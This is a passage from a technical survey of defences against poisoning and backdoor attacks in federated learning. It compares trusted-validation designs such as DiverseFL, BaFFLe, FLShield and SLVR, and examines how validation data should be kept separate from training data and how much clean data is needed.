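SafeFL's 100 artificial examples are also few for Tiny-ImageNet, a test dataset with 200 classes. At least half the classes would have no example of their own, although an artificial label can be spread over several classes. SafeFL-CL still classified at least 95% of clients correctly under most attacks on this dataset. Detecting these attacks evidently did not require an example of every class, but detecting an attack on a single rare class might.

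No experiment on ClipFL, GuardFed or SafeFL deliberately left a class out of the generated data to test the effect on clients that held it. To check whether SafeFL made the CIFAR-10 model less fair, Dou and colleagues divided the ten classes into odd- and even-numbered groups. They found about the same disparity as with FedAvg, but comparing such large, arbitrary groups provides little evidence about rare cases.

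Generated labels can be wrong in ways that more data will not correct. An image generator's label is the class that the operator asked for. CIFAR-100 has a class called "ray", meaning the fish, but a generator given only that word might draw rays of light, possibly in every image of the class. An operator could inspect a few images of each class or ask a vision-language model which class name fits each image best. Morafah and colleagues report neither such a check nor a test with deliberately mislabelled images.

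A copula treats the label as another column and can lose the label's connection to the other columns. Suppose two yes-or-no answers are independent and evenly split, and the correct label is "yes" only when they differ. Neither answer alone is related to the label. The copula records only relationships between pairs of columns, so it generates labels at random and gets half of them wrong. Real data are seldom this extreme, but any pattern that depends on a combination of columns will weaken. Li and colleagues did not measure how many of their generated labels were wrong.

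SafeFL's labels are harder to check because the server adjusts them together with the examples, which may not look like anything recognizable. A person could not tell which labels were right, so the server can only test whether the generated set separates honest models from malicious ones. That test requires some models already known to be honest.

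## Can clients contribute validation data without revealing it?

The clients hold the data that a trusted set should resemble, but they joined a federation to avoid handing it over. Their updates can also leak training examples, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method of adding up the updates so that the server sees only the total. This protects honest clients, but it also prevents the server from checking updates one by one, so a malicious update can go undetected.

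Several designs try to test each update without exposing the clients' data, and they differ in what clients send. In DiverseFL, clients send a few examples to a protected area of the server's processor. In BaFFLe and FLShield, clients keep their data and report how well a model did on it. In SLVR, clients split their examples into pieces that are meaningless on their own and send them to several parties that compute on them jointly.

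### Sending samples to an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Before sending anything, a client can check which program is running inside through remote attestation, a proof generated by the hardware. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (Prakash, Hashemi et al., 2020) describes DiverseFL, which uses SGX, Intel's version of this technology.

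1. Before training starts, each client encrypts 1% to 3% of its examples, with the same mix of labels as its full dataset, and sends them to the enclave. It does this only once.
2. In each round, the clients train and send their updates to the enclave. Meanwhile, the enclave trains the global model on each client's sample, which produces a separate reference update for every client.
3. The enclave compares each update with that client's own reference, drops the updates that fail, and averages the rest.

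If v is the client's reference and g the update it sent, g passes when

⟨v, g⟩ > 0 and 0.5 < ‖g‖/‖v‖ < 2

Giving each client its own reference removes a major cause of false rejection. If the only client with a rare class sends the update (0, 1), FLTrust gives it no weight when the general reference is (1, 0). DiverseFL computes that client's reference from its own rare examples, so the reference also points roughly towards (0, 1) and the update passes.

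Prakash and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 23 clients, five of them faulty, and sorted the training data so that each client held only one or two classes. The faulty clients sent random noise, sent the same value for every parameter, reversed their updates or trained on wrong labels. When each client contributed a 3% sample of its data and the faulty clients sent random noise, DiverseFL reached 80.8% accuracy, against 81.0% for a server that knew which clients were faulty. FLTrust did much worse, even though its root dataset, 1% of the training data, was as large as all of DiverseFL's 1% samples combined, at about 22 images per client. So DiverseFL's advantage came from comparing each client with its own data rather than from having more data.

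With 17 of the 23 clients faulty, DiverseFL scored 28.5%, the same as a server that knew which clients were faulty. The six remaining clients held about a quarter of the data and so only a few of the classes, and even perfect filtering cannot replace data that only faulty clients hold.

These tests provide little evidence about malicious clients. Prakash and colleagues assume that clients are honest and supply clean samples, but may suffer hardware or software errors later. They envision accredited hospitals bound by signed agreements. A malicious client could relabel dogs as cats in both its sample and its training data. Its reference would then point the same way as its poisoned update, and the update would pass. The operator could not inspect the sample, because the enclave hides it.

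A malicious client that sent a clean sample could also exploit the loose test. If its reference is (1, 0), the update (0.01, 1.9) passes both conditions and counts as much as any other. FLTrust would give it a trust score of about 0.005.

Prakash and colleagues also give a convergence theorem for any number of faulty clients. It bounds the error after each round by the previous error times a factor, plus a constant, so it is useful only if the factor is below 1. At the theorem's step size, the factor is at least √(1 − κ²/4) + κ, where κ is the ratio of the loss's smallest curvature to its largest and lies between 0 and 1. This sum always exceeds 1, so the evidence for DiverseFL comes from the experiments.

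The extra computation is modest when clients are slow. With Raspberry Pi 3 computers as clients, one enclave could prepare references for 119 to 316 clients using 1% samples, or 38 to 105 using 3% samples, in the time one client took to train and send its update. Faster clients would finish sooner, so each enclave could serve fewer of them. The enclave in these tests had only 128 MB of secure memory, and Prakash and colleagues point to later processors that offer a terabyte.

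An enclave can also protect updates without using any validation data. *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML* (Hashemi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) runs a version of Krum in this way. Krum compares every pair of updates, which is slow inside an enclave, so the enclave passes the comparisons to two graphics processors. For each update g, it sends g + r to one processor and g − r to the other, where r is random noise chosen to add the same amount to every distance and so preserve their order. This made the system more than six times faster, but the two processors must not collude, because the average of g + r and g − r is g. The method also has Krum's weaknesses, including its need for an honest majority.

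### Keeping the data at home

In *BaFFLe* (Marson, Möllering and Karame, 2020), clients test the global model. After the server averages the updates, a random group of clients runs the new model on their own data, as eCampusOntario's open textbook chapter *Defences for Federated Learning* describes. Each client compares the new model's error rates with those of earlier global models. For example, if the error rate on dogs has stayed between 10% and 12% for several rounds and then jumps to 30%, the client reports a possible attack. The server can then reject the new model.

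Marson and colleagues report that BaFFLe, using error rates for each class, detected all the backdoor attacks in their tests on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, with a false alarm rate below 5%. The design also works well with secure aggregation, because the validating clients need only the global model, which they would receive anyway.

The drawback is that the server must accept or reject the whole round. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that attackers could stop training altogether by poisoning every round. If 20% of a large population is malicious and each round draws ten clients, only about 11% of rounds (0.8¹⁰) will contain no malicious client. Kabir and colleagues also claim that BaFFLe misses targeted attacks that leave overall performance intact, but this is hard to reconcile with BaFFLe's results on backdoors.

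FLShield tests smaller groups of updates, so the server can drop some clients and keep the rest. It does not send an individual client's model to other clients, who might try to reconstruct training examples from it. Instead, they receive blends:

1. For each client update gᵢ, the server builds the model w + 0.25gᵢ + 0.75hᵢ, where w is the global model and hᵢ is a weighted average of the other updates. The weights favour updates that point the same way as gᵢ and exclude those that point the opposite way. In a cheaper version for large federations, the server groups similar updates and averages each group.
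2. A random panel of clients tests the blends. For each class, a validator reports how much the blend lowers the loss compared with the current global model. It leaves a blank if it has too few examples of a class, and the server fills in an estimate.
3. The server discards reports that look unlike the others and averages the rest. Each blend's score is its result on its worst class.
4. The server keeps the best half of the blends, shortens any overlong updates behind them, and averages those updates.

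Scoring a blend by its worst class makes a targeted attack easier to see. If a blend lowers the loss by 0.05 on nine classes and raises it by 0.4 on dogs, the average improvement is 0.005, which looks harmless, but the worst-class score is −0.4. In a label-flipping test on CIFAR-10, where malicious clients relabelled automobiles as trucks, the model recognised 83.6% of automobiles with worst-class scoring and 73.0% with average scoring.

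The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the clients malicious.

| Rule | Automobiles recognised under label flipping | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| FLTrust | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| FLShield, groups | 81.1% | 1.7% |
| FLShield, one blend per client | 83.6% | 1.7% |
| Perfect removal of malicious clients | 83.6% | 2.8% |

The validators did not need examples of the backdoor's trigger. A malicious client that trains partly on triggered images learns less from normal ones, so its blend lowers the ordinary loss less than honest blends do. Kabir and colleagues found that an attacker could reach the top half by poisoning very few of the 64 examples in each batch, but the backdoor then failed even under plain averaging. A malicious client with much more clean data than the others might escape this trade-off, but they did not test that case.

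FLShield also rejects honest clients by design. The version with one blend per client discards about half of all updates in every round, even when no clients are malicious. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it accepted 87% of honest updates, close to the most it could accept with 40% of clients malicious.

### Splitting data into secret shares

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from secret inputs and learn only the result. MPC protocols often use secret sharing. To share the number 7 among three parties, a client might pick two random numbers, 45 and 80, and choose the third, 84, so that the sum of all three leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. None of the three numbers reveals anything about the secret by itself.

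The parties can still do arithmetic with the pieces. If another client shares the number 10 as 20, 50 and 41, each party adds its two pieces and gets 65, 130 and 125. These sum to 320, and dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 17, the correct total. The parties can also multiply and compare shared numbers, but they must exchange messages to do so, which makes testing a neural network slow.

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) applies this to validation. Let m be the number of malicious clients the operator expects.

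1. Each client secret-shares its update and a few of its training examples with the computing parties, which can be the servers of several organisations.
2. For each client, the parties randomly pick a committee of 2m + 1 clients. The members do no testing themselves. The parties use the examples they have shared.
3. On each member's examples, the parties calculate the accuracy of the tested client's model minus that of the current global model. This gain is the member's score.
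4. They sort the 2m + 1 scores, drop the m/2 highest and the m/2 lowest, and average the remaining m + 1.
5. They rank the clients by this average and drop the m lowest.
6. They also drop any update longer than a set multiple of the median length, such as 1.5 times.
7. They add up the updates that passed and reveal only the combined result.

The individual scores and the list of rejected clients stay secret. Clients can also share new examples over time, so the trusted set can follow changes in their data.

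Choi and colleagues compared SLVR with four simpler checks that other secure systems use. Three of these checks relied on 10,000 public examples from the same collection as the clients' data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds with 100 clients, ten of them malicious.

| Check | Random noise | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit set from clients' updates | 0.778 | 0.218 |
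| Length limit set from public data | 0.784 | 0.122 |
| Distance from a public-data reference | 0.771 | 0.291 |
| Cosine with the previous global update, with a cut-off from public data | 0.770 | 0.221 |
| SLVR, accuracy | 0.772 | 0.733 |
| SLVR, confidence | 0.775 | 0.735 |

Under simple attacks, the rules hardly differed. Under attacks tailored to each rule, SLVR reached 0.733, compared with 0.291 for the best rule using public data. On MNIST, an easier task, the corresponding figures were 0.974 and 0.965.

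The large gap on CIFAR-10 does not show that the clients' private examples are better than public ones, because SLVR measures accuracy while the other rules measure only length, distance or direction. A fairer test would have run SLVR's accuracy check on the 10,000 public examples, but Choi and colleagues report none. They also did not include FLTrust in its original form, and none of the four attacks planted a backdoor.

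SLVR's confidence version needs no labels because it scores a model by the probability the model assigns to its top prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. This roughly halves the overhead of the check, but a malicious client could make its model more confident without making it more accurate, for instance by enlarging the weights in the last layer. The length limit restricts this but does not prevent it. The adaptive attack that Choi and colleagues describe aimed for high accuracy, so it did not test this weakness.

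### What the secret computation costs

Choi and colleagues measured overhead separately, with three computing parties, 10 or 20 clients and ten validation examples per client. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 parameters and ResNet-18 has about 11 million. The table shows the total overhead of the length check, accuracy check and ranking for one round.

| Network and clients | Time, local network | Time, wide-area network | Data exchanged |
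|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 10 clients | 17 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 69 MB |
| LeNet-5, 20 clients | 25 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 155 MB |
| ResNet-18, 10 clients | 7.9 minutes | 42 minutes | 6.8 GB |
| ResNet-18, 20 clients | 13 minutes | 72 minutes | 11.7 GB |

The parties could run the length and accuracy checks at the same time, which would shorten the slowest case to about 58 minutes. At that rate, 500 rounds would take 20 days, not counting the clients' own training.

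The accuracy tests used 100 clients, but the overhead tests used at most 20. Larger federations need more committees, with more members in each. With 20 clients and 10% malicious, each committee has five members, so the parties evaluate 100 pairs of a client's model and a member's examples. With 100 clients, each committee has 21 members, which makes 2,100 pairs. The running time may grow more slowly than the number of pairs, because the parties can test many pairs in parallel, but Choi and colleagues did not measure it at 100 clients.

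These figures come from one laptop that simulated the parties and the network between them, so dedicated servers would probably be faster. However, the tests assumed that the computing parties would follow the protocol, and protecting against parties that cheat would take more work. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that large federations and models still require a lot of computing resources.

### When attackers supply the validation data

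An operator that collects its own trusted set controls what goes into it, but when clients contribute validation data, a malicious client can poison that data as well as its update. In SLVR, it might share mislabelled examples that make an accomplice's model look accurate and honest models look bad. At the extreme, its examples give every malicious model the highest possible score, +1, and every honest model the lowest, −1.

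With m = 10, a committee has 21 members. The parties drop the five highest and five lowest scores and average the other 11. Suppose all ten attackers sit on the committee that tests an accomplice's model, which lowers accuracy on the honest members' data by 0.3. Each attacker reports a score of +1, and trimming removes only five of these. The other five are averaged with six honest scores, so the model's average is (5 × 1 + 6 × (−0.3))/11, or about 0.29. An honest model that raises accuracy by 0.02 would rank below it. The committee's honest majority does not prevent this, because the five remaining false scores still count toward the average.

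Random selection makes such a committee very unlikely. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, the chance that exactly k of them are on a committee of 21 is

P(k) = C(10, k) · C(90, 21 − k) / C(100, 21)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Attackers on the committee | Chance | Hostile scores that survive trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 99.47% | None |
| 6 | 0.47% | 1 |
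| 7 | 0.05% | 2 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.004% | 3 to 5 |

The chance that a committee has more than five attackers is therefore about 0.53%, and the chance that all ten members are attackers is about 1 in 49 million. But the parties pick new committees every round, and ten of these test malicious models. Over 500 rounds, committees with more than five attackers will test about 26 malicious models.

One surviving hostile score can help only a mildly harmful model pass. If the model lowers accuracy by 0.05 on honest data, its average score becomes (1 − 10 × 0.05)/11, or about 0.05, which may be enough to pass. If it lowers accuracy by 0.3, the average is still about −0.18. Hostile scores can also exclude honest clients. Each round, 90 committees test honest models, and on average about one of these committees every two rounds has more than five attackers.

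The protection weakens quickly as the malicious share grows. With 20 malicious clients and a correctly sized committee of 41, the parties drop ten scores from each end, and the chance that the committee includes more than ten attackers is about 12%. If the operator expected ten malicious clients when there were 20, it would use committees of 21, and a committee would include more than five attackers 21% of the time. Dropping m scores from each end would leave only the median, which always lies within the range of the honest scores. But the median is coarse, because accuracy on ten examples changes only in steps of 0.1.

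Choi and colleagues included hostile validation data in their adaptive attack by letting malicious clients set their scores directly to +1 or −1. They prove that no other manipulation of the scores could help the attacker more. SLVR's result of 0.733 already reflects this manipulation. With 20% malicious clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still about 72% after 1,000 rounds, so the occasional bad committee did not ruin training.

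The malicious updates in this attack were less extreme than the scores. The attacker chose the largest harmful change that still left its model as accurate on the attacker's own data as the better half of the honest models. This makes sense if the committee is honest, but an attacker that expects hostile scores to help it could take more risk. The attack therefore does not establish SLVR's lowest possible accuracy.

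FLShield's server looks for dishonest validators instead of trimming scores. Each validator reports on many models and classes, so the server can compare whole reports and discard those with an unusual pattern. Kabir and colleagues tested two attacks on this filter. In one, malicious validators used optimisation to find reports that would look normal and favour malicious models. In the other, they changed their true results just enough to move malicious models into the top half.

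The table shows how much the filter mattered when validators made these small changes in the label-flipping test on CIFAR-10.

| | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates accepted | Automobiles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 10% | 27% | 15.7% |
| With the filter | 100% | 87% | 83.4% |

Without the filter, the malicious validators nearly controlled the selection. With it, both versions of FLShield rejected all malicious updates in every combination that Kabir and colleagues tested except one. In that one, the version that groups clients rejected 90% of them under the backdoor attack, but the backdoor still succeeded only 2.5% of the time.

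This filter works only if honest clients send similar reports. When half of each client's examples came from a single class, reports from clients with different main classes differed barely more than reports from clients with the same main class, because clients reported each class separately. A class that few clients hold is harder to handle, because the server must estimate most of the reports for it.

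The filter also works only if most of the panel is honest. If 40% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 25 validators at random, about 15% of panels will have a malicious majority. The server could then discard the honest reports as outliers.

### What each design reveals, and to whom

| Design | What leaves the client | Whom the client must trust |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseFL | Encrypted examples and its encrypted update | The maker of the processor and whoever checks the enclave's program |
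| BaFFLe | Its update and a verdict on the global model | The server, unless secure aggregation hides the update |
| FLShield | Its update and the loss changes for each class | The server |
| SLVR | Secret shares of examples and of its update | Most of the computing parties |

In DiverseFL and SLVR, clients' examples leave the device, so a failure could expose the data themselves. Prakash and colleagues exclude attacks that read secrets from a processor's power consumption or electromagnetic signals. An operator has physical access to its own server, so clients who fear the operator cannot ignore such attacks. The enclave also keeps the samples throughout training, so an attacker has that long to extract them.

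SLVR's security proof assumes that fewer than half the computing parties are corrupt, which means at most one of three. In the three-party scheme that Choi and colleagues used, any two parties could combine their pieces and read every client's examples and update, so using three departments of the same company would offer little protection. Three competing hospitals might have good reasons not to collude. A single corrupt party can still stop a round, because the protocol guarantees a correct result only if nobody aborts it.

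FLShield keeps examples on the device, but its server normally sees every update and every validation report. A blank in a report shows that the client has few or no examples of a class, which could be sensitive if the classes are diseases. Kabir and colleagues describe a version that uses two-party computation to protect clients from a server that follows the protocol but tries to infer their private data.

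They also tested whether malicious validators could reconstruct training images from the blends. The reconstructions were unrecognisable, even when the attacker knew the private labels and some of the network's internal statistics. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reconstruction method. In the version that groups clients, a group might contain only one client, and the "blend" would then be that client's own model. An operator could avoid this by setting a minimum group size.

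None of the four designs hides the global model, which can reveal information about the training data. Choi and colleagues treat this leakage as outside SLVR's scope.

Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, which can reduce the need to trust whoever runs a check. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), each client proves the cosine similarity between its model and a benchmark model. The server sees only this score and a hash of the client's model until it selects the client for aggregation. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the party combining the updates instead proves that it excluded outliers and averaged the rest correctly. Average accuracy fell by less than 4% under the attacks tested, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes.

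Zero-knowledge proofs do not supply clean data. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* trains its benchmark model on clean data, which someone still has to find. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a validator ran the right test on a particular set of examples, but not that the examples were labeled correctly.

### Adding noise to the samples

Clients could also alter their samples before releasing them. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any output. It is usually achieved by adding random noise, and a setting called ε controls the amount, with smaller values giving more privacy. In principle, clients could publish noisy or artificial examples with this guarantee, and the server could use them as an ordinary trusted set. Prakash et al., Kabir et al. and Choi et al. did not test this. Choi et al. suggest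 combining SLVR with differential privacy to protect the global model, not to release validation samples.

A simple case shows why the noise could be a problem. To protect only the labels in a ten-class task, a client could keep each true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 9) and otherwise replace it with a random wrong one. At ε = 3, about 31% of the labels would be wrong. By the earlier formula for random label errors, the gap in measured accuracy between a good model and a bad one would shrink by about a third, so the server would need more examples to tell them apart. The images would still be unprotected, and hiding them would take much more noise. The server also could not tell a client's honest noise from deliberately wrong labels.

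## Why must validation data be kept separate from training data?

Clients that contribute validation examples usually train on them too, which breaks the basic machine learning rule that a model should be tested on data it has not learned from. In federated learning, four problems fall under this rule. First, a client may have trained on the examples that the server uses to judge it. Second, the global model may have trained on them. Third, the server may reuse the same few examples so often that its choices overfit to them. Fourth, an attacker may know the examples, or a cut-off calculated from them, and design its updates to pass the server's check.

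### Clients that trained on the trusted set

The trusted set and the clients' data can easily overlap by accident. A client may have downloaded the same public dataset as the operator. A volunteer who shares a few photographs with the operator keeps the originals on the phone, where they remain training data.

Suppose the server scores models by their accuracy on 100 trusted examples. Client A has none of these examples, and its model is right on 80% of new data. Client B's model is right on 75% of new data, but it has memorised 40 of the 100 examples. B's expected score is 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 85, so it ranks above A, whose expected score is 80, despite being less accurate on new data. In general, a model with true accuracy a that has memorised a share s of the trusted set has an expected score of a + s(1 − a).

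| Share of the trusted set memorised | Score of a model with 75% true accuracy | Score of a model with 60% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 60 |
| 20% | 80 | 68 |
| 50% | 87.5 | 80 |

B matches A at an overlap of 20%, and a model with 60% accuracy matches A at 50%. Honest clients that share no examples with the server then look worse than they are, and the server may reject them. The table assumes perfect memorisation, which usually takes many passes over the data, so a client that trains briefly would gain less from the overlap.

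Rules that compare the directions of updates can favour clients whose data overlap with the server's, even without memorisation. In the earlier rough calculation for FLTrust, each honest update was a useful part of length 1 plus a random error of length 3. The cosine between the server's update and a client's was then 1/10. If the server and client train on equally many examples and share a fraction s of them, their errors partly coincide and the cosine becomes (1 + 9s)/10. An overlap of one tenth raises it to 0.19, which nearly doubles the client's trust score. Cao and colleagues removed the root examples from the clients' data, so their experiments do not measure this effect.

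Deleting identical files does not remove all the overlap between training and validation data, because two photographs taken a second apart, or two scans of the same patient, are different files with nearly the same content. Assigning all the data from one person or device to the same set is safer. The server cannot inspect the clients' data, but it can ask clients who volunteer validation samples to exclude those samples from their own training. Malicious clients can ignore this request, and any samples they supply may be poisoned.

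### A global model that trained on the trusted set

If an operator with little clean data also uses it for training, the server may reject useful updates. Suppose the global model has trained on the clean data until its loss there is 0.02, while its loss on new data is 0.50. An honest client sends an update that lowers the loss on new data to 0.48 but disturbs what the model has memorised, raising the loss on the clean data to 0.04. The server rejects the update because the loss on the clean data has doubled, and it would have given a better score to an update that changed nothing.

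FLTrust would fail in another way, because it rescales every client update to the length of the server's reference update. If the model already fits the root dataset, training on that dataset produces a very short reference update. The global model would then barely change, even if it could still learn a lot from the clients.

The same problem can begin before federated training if the starting model was trained on examples reserved for validation or testing, as happened in the drawing experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis. An operator can prevent this by recording which examples belong to each set and reusing that split at every stage.

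### Using the same examples for hundreds of rounds

The global model can overfit the trusted set even if nobody trains on it. In each round, the server favours updates that do well on those examples, and some do well only by luck. With 100 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone typically moves a model's score by four points. If 20 equally good models made independent mistakes, the highest score would be about 87%. Models from the same round make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it can build up over rounds because each round starts from the previous result and the server selects again.

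This is adaptive overfitting, in which the answers to earlier questions influence the later ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They created 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records (kept back for testing), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. They looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier, and tested it on the holdout. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate, but its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random. They had already used the holdout to choose the attributes, so it could no longer test the classifier fairly.

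Their remedy is a reusable holdout, run by an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy. The algorithm calculates it on both the training set and the holdout.
2. If the two results differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the two agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
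4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the same experiment. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks stays below roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a method for a wider class of questions, also notes this quadratic limit.

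A federated server could use each client's claimed accuracy in place of the training result, because the theorem allows any source for the first estimate. However, malicious clients could use up the budget by making false claims. If two did so in each round, a budget of 100 would last 50 rounds.

The proof also requires far more data than a typical trusted set contains. For 10,000 checks with an allowed error of ten percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one failure, the published formula requires about 2.1 million examples. Dwork and colleagues caution that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used 10,000 examples.

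The second method, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers, much like a server that accepts or rejects updates. It works because short answers reveal little about the validation data. Earlier answers totaling k bits can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next questions, so the chance of a misleading result grows by at most that factor. If 2,000 of 10,000 updates fail, there are about 2⁷²⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, and keeping the error within ten percentage points would require about 250,000 validation examples. This is a worst-case bound, and a real server might need far fewer.

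Neither guarantee would cover FLTrust as it stands, because it uses the root dataset to calculate a full reference update, which reveals much more than a noisy average or a yes-or-no answer. Thresholdout also requires the holdout to be a random sample from the population of interest. If the operator's data differ from the clients', the method can give accurate answers about the wrong population.

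*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses a similar problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants submit many models and see a score each time. The Ladder method publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so participants cannot learn from small fluctuations. In a test with 4,000 leaderboard labels, an attack that exploited earlier scores inflated its result greatly under the usual method of the competition website Kaggle, but only slightly under the Ladder.

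Reusing a holdout does not always cause noticeable harm. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder and the usual method produced nearly the same rankings, and little overfitting had occurred. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a holdout only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder.

In a federation, the Ladder would suit an operator choosing which saved global model to keep. It is poorly suited to judging individual updates, because a single honest update rarely improves the model by a clear margin. Its guarantee is also weak for small validation sets. The error bound shrinks as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of examples. With 100 examples, 500 submissions and a margin of 0.1, the full bound is above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several thousand examples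 would bring the bound down to 0.2.

Keeping a separate record for each participant also assumes that nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a data requirement proportional to the number of accounts, so an attacker with 100 fake clients could multiply it by 100.

The direct evidence from federated learning is more encouraging. Cao and colleagues used the same 100 root examples for between 1,000 and 2,500 rounds, depending on the dataset, and FLTrust still did well on separate test data. Reuse therefore did not ruin training, but fresh examples might have worked better, and they did not compare the two. Their theorem allows for reuse because it covers every possible model at once. However, its error term grows roughly with √(d/m), where d is the number of model parameters and m the number of root examples, so the guarantee is weak for a large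 network and 100 examples.

Repeated use is also why the final test set must stay out of every earlier step. Kaggle follows this rule by dividing its test data. In the competition that Blum and Hardt examined, Kaggle used 3,600 examples for the public scores while the contest ran and another 8,400 for the final ranking.

### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who knows the trusted examples can make its model do well on them, and one who knows the cut-off for flagging updates can stay just inside it. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) considers a server that flags an update if its accuracy on validation data falls too far below that of the other updates combined. A stricter cut-off catches more attacks but also flags honest clients whose data happen to differ. The paper reports that a single malicious client that took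 the server's checks into account could avoid detection in almost every round and still make the model misclassify a chosen image.

Choi and colleagues point out that three earlier secure systems, RoFL, EIFFeL and ELSA, are designed to broadcast their cut-offs in every round. SLVR keeps its cut-off and validation examples inside the secret computation. Its results do not show how much this secrecy helped, because its check also measured something different from the others.

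Secrecy may also weaken over time, because clients normally receive the new global model after each round, and an attacker with many clients may learn from it which kinds of update the server accepts. The server can slow this learning by withholding individual scores and changing the validation examples. The defence should still work if the attacker discovers the secret, as FLTrust did in tests against an attacker who knew its reference update.

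### Two apparent exceptions

FLTrust keeps its root dataset separate from the data used to train the global model, even though the server trains on the root dataset in every round. The root examples are not in the clients' data. The server starts from the current global model each time, discards the model it trained, and leaves its own update out of the average.

Suppose 80 honest clients each have a trust score of 0.1, for a total of 8. If the server's update were included with a score of 1, it would get a ninth of the total weight, as much as ten clients. The random error from the same 100 examples would then enter the global model in every round. If the update is left out, the root dataset affects only the clients' weights and the length of the step, so much less information from it reaches the global model.

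SLVR breaks the rule more clearly, because clients submit a random part of their own training data as validation data. These examples can still test another client's update, because that client has not trained on them, but the global model has, through the contributor's earlier updates. SLVR subtracts the global model's accuracy from the tested model's accuracy, which cancels some of this advantage but limits how high an update can score. If the global model is right on all ten of a contributor's examples, no update can score above 0. A useful update that gets one of them wrong scores −0.1, which is lower than the 0 given to an update that changes nothing. The check can still detect a harmful update that scores −0.3, but it cannot recognise an improvement.

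Clients could avoid this by leaving the examples they submit out of their own training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average client had about 400 images, so holding back ten would reduce its training data by 2.5%. The published protocol also does not bar clients from the committees that test their own updates. With 100 clients and committees of 21, a client has a 21% chance of being chosen to test its own update. Trimming would often remove the resulting high score, but excluding the client from that committee is simpler.

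### Dividing and replacing the data

An operator should divide its data by person, device or source before doing anything else with them. For illustration, an operator with 1,000 verified examples might divide them as follows.

| Set | Examples | Use | When to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set | 500 | Judging updates, with 100 examples drawn at random in each round | After a leak, a change in the clients' data or signs of overfitting |
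| Tuning data | 200 | Choosing cut-offs and deciding when to stop | After comparing many settings |
| Final test set | 300 | Measuring the finished model once | After its result has influenced another version |

Drawing a new sample each round makes it harder for an attacker to tailor an update to the exact examples in use, but it also makes each judgement noisier than using all 500 would.

The operator can check for overfitting by comparing the global model's accuracy on the trusted set with its accuracy on the tuning data. At 90% accuracy, chance typically produces a gap of about 2.5 points between sets of these sizes. If the model does more than five points better on the trusted set, the operator has good reason to replace that set.

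The operator should also replace the trusted set if an outsider may have seen it, if one of its contributors turns out to be malicious, or if new kinds of clients join. Choi and colleagues simulated the last case by switching some clients from MNIST digits to photographs of house numbers. Two checks with limits set from a fixed MNIST sample rejected every update from those clients.

The operator can train on retired trusted examples if they are clean. Once the global model has trained on them, they should not return to the trusted set or the final test set.

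## How much clean data is enough?

The number of clean examples a server needs depends on what it measures, how much harm it must detect and which kinds of input matter. Published systems have used from ten to several thousand examples. Accuracy is the easiest measure to start with, because a short formula gives its random error.

### Sampling error

If a model's true accuracy is a, its accuracy on n randomly chosen examples will typically differ from a by about the standard error, √(a(1 − a)/n). At 90% accuracy, this is 3 percentage points with 100 examples and about 0.95 with 1,000. Halving the standard error requires four times as many examples.

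A server usually compares two models on the same examples, such as a client's model and the current global model. Only the examples that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in their accuracy. If these make up a share q of the n examples, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/n), which is 3.2 percentage points for q = 10% and n = 100. Two models that were each 90% accurate and made independent mistakes would have q = 18%, which raises the standard error to 4.2 points. Models from the same round start from the same global model, so they usually share many mistakes and q is smaller.

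These formulas assume that the trusted set is a random sample of the data the model is meant to handle.

### False rejections and missed attacks

Suppose a server rejects any client whose model scores more than 2.5 points below the global model on the trusted set. An honest update leaves true accuracy unchanged, and a malicious one lowers it by 5 points. In both cases, q is 10%. The normal approximation then gives these error rates:

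| Trusted examples | Standard error of the difference | Honest updates rejected | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 21% | 21% |
| 500 | 1.4 points | 4% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 0.6% | 0.6% |

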